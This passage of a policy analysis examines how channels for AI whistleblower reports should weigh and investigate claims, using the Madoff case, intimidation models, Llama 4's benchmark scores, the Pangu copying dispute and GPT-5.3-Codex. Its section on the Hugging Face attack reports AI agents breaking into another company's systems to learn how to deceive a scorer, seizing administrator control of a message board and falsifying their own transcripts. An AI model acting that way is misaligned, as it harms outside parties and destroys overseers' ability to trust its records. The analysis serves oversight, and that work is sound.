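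Lists of well-known cases can be used to test the rules of thumb that a busy channel might adopt. At least ten of the people who made these reports had a grudge, and at least six had taken part in the wrongdoing. A channel that set aside reports from such employees would have missed a large share of these cases. This shows that judging a reporter's motive is a bad substitute for checking the claim. It doesn't prove that a grudge is harmless, since people with grudges may also make many false reports that never reached the lists.

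Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and half went outside. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside. The wrongdoing was still going on in four out of five cases, and where its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. The loss from a false dismissal (L) often grows with every month the channel waits, so L should be larger for a report about a continuing practice than for one about a single event that is over.

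One of the 30 was Harry Markopolos, an outsider who warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. He first wrote in 2000 and sent a detailed analysis in 2005. The agency then opened an inquiry but closed it without discovering the fraud, which collapsed in December 2008 and cost investors close to $20 billion of their own money. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that its staff had never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party. A lower intake threshold would have made no difference, because the report had already passed. The inquiry failed because the staff relied on what the suspect gave them, which made q very small.

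### How mistakes affect later behaviour

The calculation so far has treated each report separately, but companies and employees adjust to how a channel handles reports. Beri and Baker, drawing on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, describe how false alarms can weaken a law. If a company expects to be fined whether or not it obeys, it has less reason to obey.

Suppose a company gains 20 by breaking a rule and the fine is 100. If reports lead to fines for half of the companies that break the rule and 5% of those that don't, breaking it raises the expected fine by 45, so the company does better to comply. If reports instead lead to fines for 40% of innocent companies, breaking the rule raises the expected fine by only 10, which is less than the company gains.

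The damage here comes from upholding false reports, though an inquiry nearly as painful as a fine could have a similar effect. A channel can therefore accept weak reports without weakening the law, as long as it starts with modest inquiries and requires good evidence before reaching a finding. Beri and Baker make much the same point about rewards, which attract false tips as well as true ones. They argue that compliance depends on how often false tips succeed. However, thousands of unsuccessful false tips still take up the time of the people who read them.

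An employee who watches a colleague report a real problem and get a form letter will probably not report the next problem she sees. Wrongly dismissing the colleague's report therefore also loses whatever the employee would have reported, which is a reason to set L higher than the harm described in the report. It's also a reason to explain a dismissal in enough detail that the reporter can see what the staff checked.

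The intake rule doesn't account for retaliation. If opening an inquiry reveals who complained, the reporter may lose her job even when the inquiry succeeds. The channel should count that risk against opening one, though it would be useless if it protected reporters by never opening inquiries.

### When an inquiry gives the reporter away

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies this problem with a mathematical model of three participants. One may misbehave, another sees what he does and can report it, and the third decides whether to intervene. Nobody can verify the report, and the accused can threaten to punish the person who made it.

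In the invented company, these would be the manager, the evaluator and the channel. Suppose the channel opens an inquiry whenever someone reports, and only then. The manager tells the evaluator that he will end her career if an inquiry ever opens. If she believes him, she stays quiet, no inquiry opens, and he never has to carry out the threat. The threat works because only a report can cause an inquiry.

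Now suppose the channel also investigates one in five published test results, chosen at random. An inquiry may then arrive even if the evaluator has said nothing. The manager has to either punish someone who kept quiet, which may lose him a good colleague and make others doubt that silence protects them, or do nothing and show that he didn't mean his threat. If these consequences are bad enough for him, he won't make the threat, and the evaluator can report.

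Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too closely to reports stops receiving information, so it has to make the connection between reports and interventions less clear. A channel can do this without ignoring true reports if it also opens enough inquiries without a report.

Random inquiries also give reporters cover, as an embedded assessor's monthly checks would, quite apart from the manager's threats. Suppose that someone complains about 5% of a developer's published results and that the channel investigates every complaint. When an inquiry into one result arrives, the company can estimate how likely it is that somebody complained:

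| Other results that the channel picks at random | Probability that a complaint prompted the inquiry |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

These inquiries may do more good than harm. If 2% of published results came from the wrong version of a model, that rate would exceed the 1% threshold worked out above for asking a single narrow question, even about a result chosen at random. Such a question would probably do less harm than one prompted by a complaint, because the engineers who receive it have no reason to think that anyone has accused them.

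The developer has to believe that the choice is random. A channel could announce in advance how many results it will check each year, draw them by public lottery, and add the results it has received complaints about before sending the list. It must word every request the same way. If most requests ask for the date of a run and one asks who edited the table on a particular Tuesday, the developer can tell which request came from a complaint, and the lottery doesn't protect the person who made it.

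The model also gives a reason to be careful with counts of reports. A developer's staff may stop complaining because they have less to complain about or because their managers have become better at intimidating them. Random inquiries help to distinguish these explanations, because the channel can check whether it is also finding fewer problems at that developer.

Harsher penalties can make accusations less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) presents a related model of a person in power who may commit crimes against several people, each of whom then decides whether to accuse him. When the punishment is very large compared with what he gains from a crime, the accusations can become almost uninformative, and crime remains likely. Pei and Strulovici propose a smaller punishment as one remedy.

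Part of the reason is that each victim is more willing to speak if the others do, while an offender who fears several accusers limits himself to few victims. The model fits AI developers only loosely, because a misleading test table is one act that several colleagues may have seen, not a separate wrong against each of them. Still, if a channel can respond only with a ruinous fine, employees may hesitate to accuse their company, and the channel's staff may hesitate to believe them. Employees would find it easier to ask for an order to repeat the tests, and staff would find it easier to issue one on modest evidence.

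Random inquiries can't disguise every report. If the evaluator complains about the published table, the channel can hide her complaint among its routine requests for test records. But if she reports what the manager said at her desk, he will know who repeated it as soon as anyone asks him about that conversation.

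## What outside investigators have managed to verify

No investigator can establish what the manager said at the evaluator's desk if nobody else heard it. Most disputes leave more evidence, and some of it is outside the accused company's control. In the Madoff case, investigators could have obtained that outside evidence with a phone call.

### Bernard Madoff's trades

Harry Markopolos, the analyst who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff, had no access to Madoff's files. He compared what Madoff claimed with what the markets could support. The reported returns were impossibly steady, and Madoff said he traded options in unrealistic volumes. Markopolos listed about 30 warning signs and concluded that the fund was very probably a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

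After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, spent eight months investigating why the agency had missed the fraud. His Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. Staff dismissed the first two versions and opened an inquiry only after the third, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

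Even then, SEC staff doubted Markopolos because of who he was. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes a message in which one investigator admitted to "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Staff also discounted him because he was neither an insider nor an investor, according to Benefits Canada. He didn't need to be either, because they could check his argument against market data. They turned down his offers of further evidence and spent most of the inquiry on other questions, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser.

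Over the years, SEC staff had at least six chances to check Madoff's trades with somebody else:

| Inquiry | Outside record | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Holdings at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a central record-keeper for American securities | Took DTC's records from Madoff instead of asking DTC |
| First examination of 2004–05 | Trading data from NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a request but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
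| Second examination of 2004–05 | Records of a firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account had no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
| Enforcement inquiry opened in 2006 | NASD's record of his options positions on one date | Learned that he had none, and did not follow up |
| The same inquiry | Records of European firms he said he traded with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |
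| The same inquiry | His account at DTC | Got the account number from Madoff and never checked it |

Madoff expected the last of these to expose him. He later told the inspector general's office, "I thought it was the end, game over," according to the ABA Journal.

Two of the requests were answered, and both answers showed no record of the trades. Finding nothing meant little in the case of the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, but the firm that cleared Madoff's trades would have had a record of them, so its absence was close to proof that he hadn't made them. Instead of acting on this, the staff took their questions back to Madoff and accepted his answers, even implausible ones.

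The SEC's failed inquiries into Madoff also did harm, and some investors might have been safer without them. Madoff cited the examinations to win over investors who had doubts about him, and some felt reassured because the SEC had found no fraud.

The SEC inspector general's own inquiry was much better. Within two days of the request to investigate, he ordered the whole agency to preserve its records. His team searched about 3.7 million emails, took testimony from or interviewed 122 people, and got trading records directly from DTC and other third parties. He reported no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff's work, and his thorough search gave that conclusion some weight. But his task was easier because he had authority over the agency's records and Madoff had already confessed.

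Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, was considering a recommendation that examiners check a sample of trades with third parties whenever someone alleges fraud. Those examiners can turn to the Depository Trust Company, but nobody keeps a comparable central register of AI safety tests, so people investigating a developer have to rely on another organisation happening to have recorded what they need.

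### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It said the investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI, these matches helped it connect its agents to the attack. Each company had found the same details in its own records before they compared notes, which is much stronger evidence than if either had accepted the other's account.

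But Hugging Face's servers could not show why the agents had attacked or what OpenAI's staff had known, and OpenAI held the records that might. OpenAI investigated with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and separately invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood published their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

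| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period covered | May to July 2026, and the response | 26 June to 13 July, almost entirely from 7 July |
| Time for the inquiry | About five weeks | Six days on site, then drafting elsewhere |
| Records | OpenAI's own systems | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
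| Who chose the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the dates; the parties agreed on seven questions |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | The outsiders wrote it; OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Main contribution | How the attack unfolded, and the warnings OpenAI missed | Why the agents attacked, how many took part and how they worked together |

OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to verify it.

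The seven questions were mostly about the agents. OpenAI requested the one about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, a question California later raised when it alleged more than 80 incidents.

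### How the outsiders checked for missing transcripts

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' activity, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators couldn't tell what they were missing.

Outside investigators found that the transcripts were incomplete by comparing them with a copy of the improvised message board that the agents used to communicate. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

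OpenAI then ran a simple search, similar to one the outside investigators had proposed, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the investigators identified the likely author of 99 messages out of 100.

The share of activity an investigator searches matters most when they find nothing. If a single agent did something far worse than the others, an investigator who searched 30% of the activity would probably miss it, while one who searched more than 90% would probably find it.

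Both sets of records came from OpenAI, which weakens the test. The company copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

Other investigators could use the same method wherever a developer keeps two records of one activity. For example, if the bills for computing time show 40 test runs but the test log lists 31, the developer has to explain the other nine.

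### What the extra days changed

The most important correction from outside investigators concerned the agents' motive. The public had first heard that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. A company that believed the first account might have concentrated on hiding the answers, which would not have addressed that motive.

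The visitors made mistakes that they would probably have published if their inquiry had been shorter. Until their third visit, they thought a label that appeared throughout the messages referred to a project phase, when it was an agent's name. On that visit they also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At the rate they eventually found, about 20 of the first 285 transcripts would have contained falsified passages. An earlier search for deception had missed these passages even though they had the transcripts.

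OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It deserves credit for inviting the team back twice, and Wijk and colleagues praised its staff as forthcoming.

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in that time, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Another company's model would have been less awkward to use, though OpenAI might not have let one read its transcripts. The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

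OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning; the private version had more than 100. It also commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators.

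Some of the most embarrassing facts came from OpenAI itself. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board during a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software hosting the board. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed such tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the attack began.

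No outsider has published a check of this account. Press coverage of the missed warnings, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), relied on OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents. The report also included essentially none of the employees' reasoning, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. The outside investigators established fairly well what the agents did, but OpenAI is still the only source on why its people let the tests continue.

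### Llama 4's score

In April 2025, outsiders checked a claim very like the evaluator's. Meta had announced its Llama 4 models with a chart that put one of them, Maverick, near the top of LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta noted in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released.

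Outsiders could show that the experimental model Meta submitted to LMArena differed from the one it released, because Meta did not control the evidence. Anyone could download the released version, and LMArena had the submitted version's name and the votes on it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena then tested the released version in the same way, and it ranked about 32nd, while the experimental version had ranked second.

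This established that the chart was a poor guide to the released model. It is less clear whether Meta meant to mislead, since it had disclosed the difference, though not prominently.

Someone who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 made a more serious allegation in an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. The writer said managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of training so the model would score well. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to early problems in the software that other companies used to run the models.

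Outsiders can partly test whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes one method, which works when the questions were published in an arbitrary order. Researchers compare the probability the model assigns to the questions in that order with the probabilities it assigns to 99 random shuffles. A model that has never seen the file should not favor any order, so the published one would have only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100.

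The method works best if the model saw the questions in order, so it could easily miss questions that staff had scattered among other training data. Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. A large drop in its score suggests that it memorised the old ones. But benchmark questions circulate online and can enter training data by accident, so neither method shows that anyone cheated. No outsider appears to have established whether anyone cheated with Llama 4.

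In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. His account supports LMArena's finding and suggests the practice went further, but it does not support the claim about training on test questions. LeCun had not led the team that built Llama 4 and had long doubted that language models were the right approach, so his remarks are useful but not decisive.

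*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on LMArena before the release. Someone who saw only the published score could not have known how many other versions there were. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the top scorer will look about 20 points better than it is. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and said that its rules let any developer test models before release.

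### Pangu's fingerprint

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE at the end of June 2025 and said it had trained the model on its own chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from its rival Alibaba. Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could compare the two models.

HonestAGI's fingerprint worked roughly like this:

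1. A language model has many layers, and each contains large tables of numbers. For one kind of table, the group calculated how widely the numbers in each layer were spread.
2. Plotted layer by layer, these figures form a curve.
3. The group drew the same curve for the other model.
4. It then calculated the correlation between the curves, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

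The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen. Critics asked how high the correlation would be between unrelated models. A reply on GitHub, which Chinese media attributed to Pangu's developers, listed correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 between pairs that included an older model from a third company, Baichuan. Models with similar designs may produce similar curves even without copying.

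HonestAGI needed to test many pairs of unrelated models before anyone could say how strongly a fingerprint score of 0.927 supported the claim that Huawei derived its model from Qwen. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of derivation was 10% before seeing the score, and 90% of derived models would score above 0.9. If 10% of independently trained models would also score that high, the result raises the probability to 50%. If only 1% would, it rises to 91%.

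A more direct method compares individual weights. Two models trained from separate random starting points have practically unrelated weights, while a copied model often stays recognisably close to the original even after further training. A developer can disguise the resemblance by rearranging the weights, and very long retraining weakens it.

A model's behaviour can sometimes settle whether it was copied. In 2024 a Chinese team accused the makers of a model called Llama 3-V, who included two Stanford students, of copying its work. The Chinese model could read ancient characters on bamboo strips because its developers had trained it on scans they had not published. Llama 3-V could read them too, and made the same mistakes. Its makers apologised and withdrew it. Nobody produced such distinctive evidence about Pangu.

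Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built its Pangu model by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source work and said it had followed the licences. That would explain why people had found Alibaba's copyright notices in Pangu's code, but the notices are weak evidence of where the weights came from.

A few days after the fingerprint appeared, an anonymous author who claimed to be on the Pangu team posted a long account on GitHub. It accused another group in the lab of repackaging rivals' models, and named an earlier Pangu model as well as the one HonestAGI had examined. The account seemed to corroborate the fingerprint, but its author could have read HonestAGI's analysis first. The claim about the earlier model was more useful because HonestAGI had not made it, but outsiders could not check it because they did not have that model's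 weights.

Huawei probably has versions of its model saved early in training that would settle the dispute. If the model was trained from scratch, it began as random numbers, so these early versions would look very different from Qwen. No outside investigator is known to have examined them.

### What can be tested without the developer

| Claim | Evidence outside the developer | What it leaves open |
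|---|---|---|
| A released model behaves in a certain way | The model itself, while people can still use it | Whether the developer knew |
| A system entered someone else's computers | The victim's logs, as with Hugging Face and the Medicare portal | Why it happened, and whether there were other victims |
| A test or transaction took place | Records of whoever else took part, such as DTC or LMArena | Anything the company did alone |
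| One model derives from another | Published weights | How strong the match is, unless someone has tested unrelated models |
| An unreleased model is dangerous | Usually none | Nearly everything |
| Managers knew about a problem | Witnesses' memories and any messages they kept | Whether the witnesses are right |
| Staff skipped a test | Usually none | Whether the test happened |

The evaluator's report contains several of these claims. If the developer sells access to the released model, outsiders can repeat the tests in the published table. Suppose the table lists a 12% completion rate on the dangerous tasks and outsiders get 31%. The gap would justify pressing the company for an explanation, but it would not prove the evaluator right, because the outsiders might have given the model better tools or more attempts. They may also be unable to repeat a biological-weapons test exactly, since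 developers often keep the questions secret for good reason.

Outsiders can learn much less about which model version produced the 12%. LMArena could identify the version of Llama 4 because Meta had sent it the model. The evaluator's company ran its own tests, so only the company's files show which version it used. If the model is unreleased, outsiders cannot repeat the tests unless the developer gives them access.

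What managers knew is harder still. A published model can show that a warning was correct, but not that anyone read it.

A skipped test leaves no trace for an outsider to find, unless the test required someone from outside the company. If the company says a contractor's biologists examined the final model, the contractor can confirm or deny it. But if the company's own staff were supposed to run the test, an investigator needs a complete log and a second record showing that the log is complete.

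## Who should settle a dispute about the merits, and how a case should be closed

Suppose an investigator gets that log and the second record and confirms that the published scores came from an earlier version of the model. The company may accept this finding but still reject the evaluator's report, arguing that the two versions hardly differ, that it never promised to test the final one, or that the released model is safe enough regardless of the published scores. Each argument depends on different evidence, and the same person may not be able to judge all of them well.

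### Four disputes in one report

The evaluator's report could lead to four kinds of merits dispute:

- what happened: which version produced the published scores?
- what the technical evidence means: do the two versions differ enough to matter?
- what a law or company promise requires: did the company have to test the version it released?
- whether the risk was acceptable: should it have released the model anyway?

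Real complaints often involve just one of these. Gallagher describes two examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI did not dispute the score but said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so the disagreement was about what the promise covered.

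Google's case was a dispute about facts. In February 2026, Google released a much-improved "Deep Think" mode and said it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a model it had already evaluated. The Midas Project suspects it ran on a new model. Google's deployment records would show which model it used.

Separating the disputes also makes evasive answers easier to spot. If a channel asks which version produced the scores and the company replies that they are "representative of the released model", the company has given an opinion on the technical evidence without answering the factual question.

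### Regulators, courts, panels and boards

| | Competence | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Good on its own rules; often short of technical staff | Can demand records where the law allows | Independent of the company, though open to political pressure | Fines, and sometimes orders to change or withdraw a model |
| Court | Best on law; relies on experts for technical matters | Can compel documents and testimony once somebody sues | Usually the strongest | Binding orders, often years later |
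| Independent technical panel | Best on models and tests | Whatever a law, a court or the developer gives it | Depends on who appoints and pays its members | Usually none |
| Company's board | Knows the business; may lack technical depth | Everything, at once | Weakest | Can stop a launch the same day |

A regulator that can demand logs should usually establish what happened, because it can start without waiting for a lawsuit. It may still need a court to make the company cooperate. California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. A company's board could get the same records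 quickly, but few outsiders would trust its account if the report accused the company's own executives.

An independent panel is best placed to interpret the technical evidence. Judges normally hear experts hired by the two sides and may struggle to choose between them, but they can also appoint their own. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, named four scientists to review the claim that implants caused disease. The panel reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link to the illnesses in dispute. A panel reviewing one AI model would have far less to read, but it would have to work much faster, since developers release several generations of models in two years.

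Courts make the final decision on what a law requires. The regulator can interpret it first, and most cases will probably end at that stage. A company can explain what it meant by its policy, but it shouldn't have the final say on a promise that others relied on.

Whether a risk was acceptable is the hardest of the four questions to assign. Technical experts can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk other people should bear. Company leaders make this decision now. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The people exposed to the risk don't choose any of these decision-makers, so a legislature should set the limit, and a regulator accountable to the legislature should apply it.

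Where there is no such limit, a court may have to set one itself. California argues in its public-nuisance claim that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The judge would have to weigh those risks and benefits without a detailed state rule.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

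On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which its safety framework calls for extra safeguards. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a breach of the framework would also break the law.

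The missing safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its monitors or sabotaging research. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability in one column and lists safeguards in the next. The list includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition.

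OpenAI relies on a phrase in the risk column, where it warns that models able to get round its controls could undermine its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", roughly the ability to carry out a task like a full cyberattack without human direction. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, says the company had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous. It says OpenAI had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

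This reading has some support. Misalignment safeguards are meant for a model that evades control, and the table describes that danger only in combination with autonomy. The column of safeguards is also headed "guidelines".

But the rule already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and its drafters could have added another. Under a second table in the framework, OpenAI may require a misalignment report for any model that has long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked category. If the cyber rule also covered only autonomous models, it would add little. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, gives the same interpretation but qualifies it with "probably".

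Both sides had the same text and agreed on a great deal. OpenAI itself had classified the model as High, and it wrote that its monitoring of internal use checked activity only afterwards and so would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the framework required more.

A decision-maker should therefore interpret the wording first. The case depends on how autonomous the model was only if the decision-maker accepts OpenAI's reading rather than the Midas Project's.

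OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this. It relied on proxies because it had no robust test of that ability. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, objects that a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability should assume the model has it. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity, rating the model High because it could not rule that capability out, but it required less certainty to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

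The system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't show that the model could run an attack on its own, since CAISI's experts were using it, but an independent panel would want to see the transcripts.

The Midas Project could make its complaint entirely from published documents. To settle the rest, an investigator would need facts that only OpenAI could supply:

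- how widely its staff used the model internally, which matters on either reading;
- the full results of the proxy tests, and what score would have counted as long-range autonomy;
- what the Safety Advisory Group saw and advised, and whether anyone disagreed;
- how staff understood the rule before February, as drafts and messages from 2025 might show.

An employee could help most with the last of these. If colleagues had spent months planning on the assumption that any High cyber model needed the safeguards, OpenAI's account of what it meant would look much weaker.

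The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, centres on the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but not for the duty to comply with a framework. The penalty depends on severity, so an honest misreading could still reduce it.

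Lawyers could argue either way about whether unclear wording should count against the developer. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they are also reluctant to penalise anyone under a rule that gave no fair warning. A strict reading might also lead developers to promise less. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, notes that it would be penalised for making good commitments and admitting that it fell short. Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, and Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy.

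Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. Someone with the two OpenAI documents could probably have interpreted the rule within a few weeks, without a subpoena. Every developer could then have learned how the state reads a framework from a short public ruling, even one that imposed no penalty.

### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU has a body for the technical part of such disputes. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission planned for up to 60 members. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk.

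An alert works like this:

1. The panel writes down the relevant facts and its reasons for suspicion, and gives a contact at the developer. It may include information it has gathered on its own initiative.
2. If it lacks information it needs for its work, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. The Commission decides whether to do so.
3. After receiving an alert, the Commission informs the member states' representatives on the European AI Board. It may then request documents or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to help.

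The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it can act before anyone has proof. But it can't order a developer to do anything, and the Commission doesn't have to follow up. Article 90 also doesn't give an employee a right to have the panel consider her report. She would report through the whistleblower tool and hope that the AI Office consulted the panel.

The panel would have been poorly suited to decide what "in conjunction with" meant in OpenAI's framework. But it could have usefully assessed whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy, provided it could link doubts about the tests to a concrete risk in Europe.

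The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert. Article 90 does not require it to publish them, so the panel may have sent one in confidence.

### Four ways to close a case

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board, a police oversight body, used to call an allegation "unsubstantiated" when the evidence could not show whether an officer had broken the rules. It now says "unable to determine", which is harder to mistake for a finding that the complaint was false. It has separate categories for alleged events that did not happen and for conduct that happened but was within police guidelines.

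Better evidence leaves fewer cases undecided. The board reported in 2020 that it could reach a clear conclusion on roughly 40% of allegations without video, and on about three-quarters of those with footage from an officer's body camera. A developer's logs might similarly help settle reports about AI.

A channel for those reports needs at least four outcomes:

| Outcome | When to use it | What should follow |
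|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | The evidence meets the finding threshold | A remedy, and an explanation to the reporter |
| Refuted | Positive evidence, or a sufficiently thorough search, shows that the claim is false | Clear the developer, publicly if the accusation was public |
| Unresolved for lack of evidence | Neither side's account is established | Name the missing records and keep the file |
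| Outside jurisdiction | The channel has no authority to decide | Refer the report elsewhere, with no opinion on whether it is true |

The channel should apply these labels to each dispute within a report. A single label for the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would hide that the parties agreed on most of the events.

"Outside jurisdiction" is the finding for closing a case that is easiest to misread as an acquittal. California said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold but still sued OpenAI over it.

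### Catching a wrong dismissal

Regulators in other fields already use the main safeguards against false dismissal:

| Safeguard | Who uses it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The US car-safety regulator, NHTSA | Anyone can petition it to investigate a defect. It must decide within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses |
| A reply from the reporter | The US Office of Special Counsel | Before it ends an inquiry into alleged retaliation, it sends the employee its proposed findings at least ten days ahead, and she may comment |
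| Review by someone new | The Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales | A victim can ask for a review of a decision not to prosecute, and a prosecutor who had no part in it looks again |
| Retained files | The SEC, since 2010 | It keeps records of preliminary inquiries that led nowhere |
| Reopening | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Its closing letters leave room to revisit a conclusion if new information arrives |

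Letting the reporter reply to the written reasons takes little effort and can be very effective, because she may see at once that the investigator searched the wrong system. For that to work, the reasons have to be specific. If the investigator writes "we checked the May test register" instead of "we reviewed the relevant records", she can point out that the team kept its results in a shared file.

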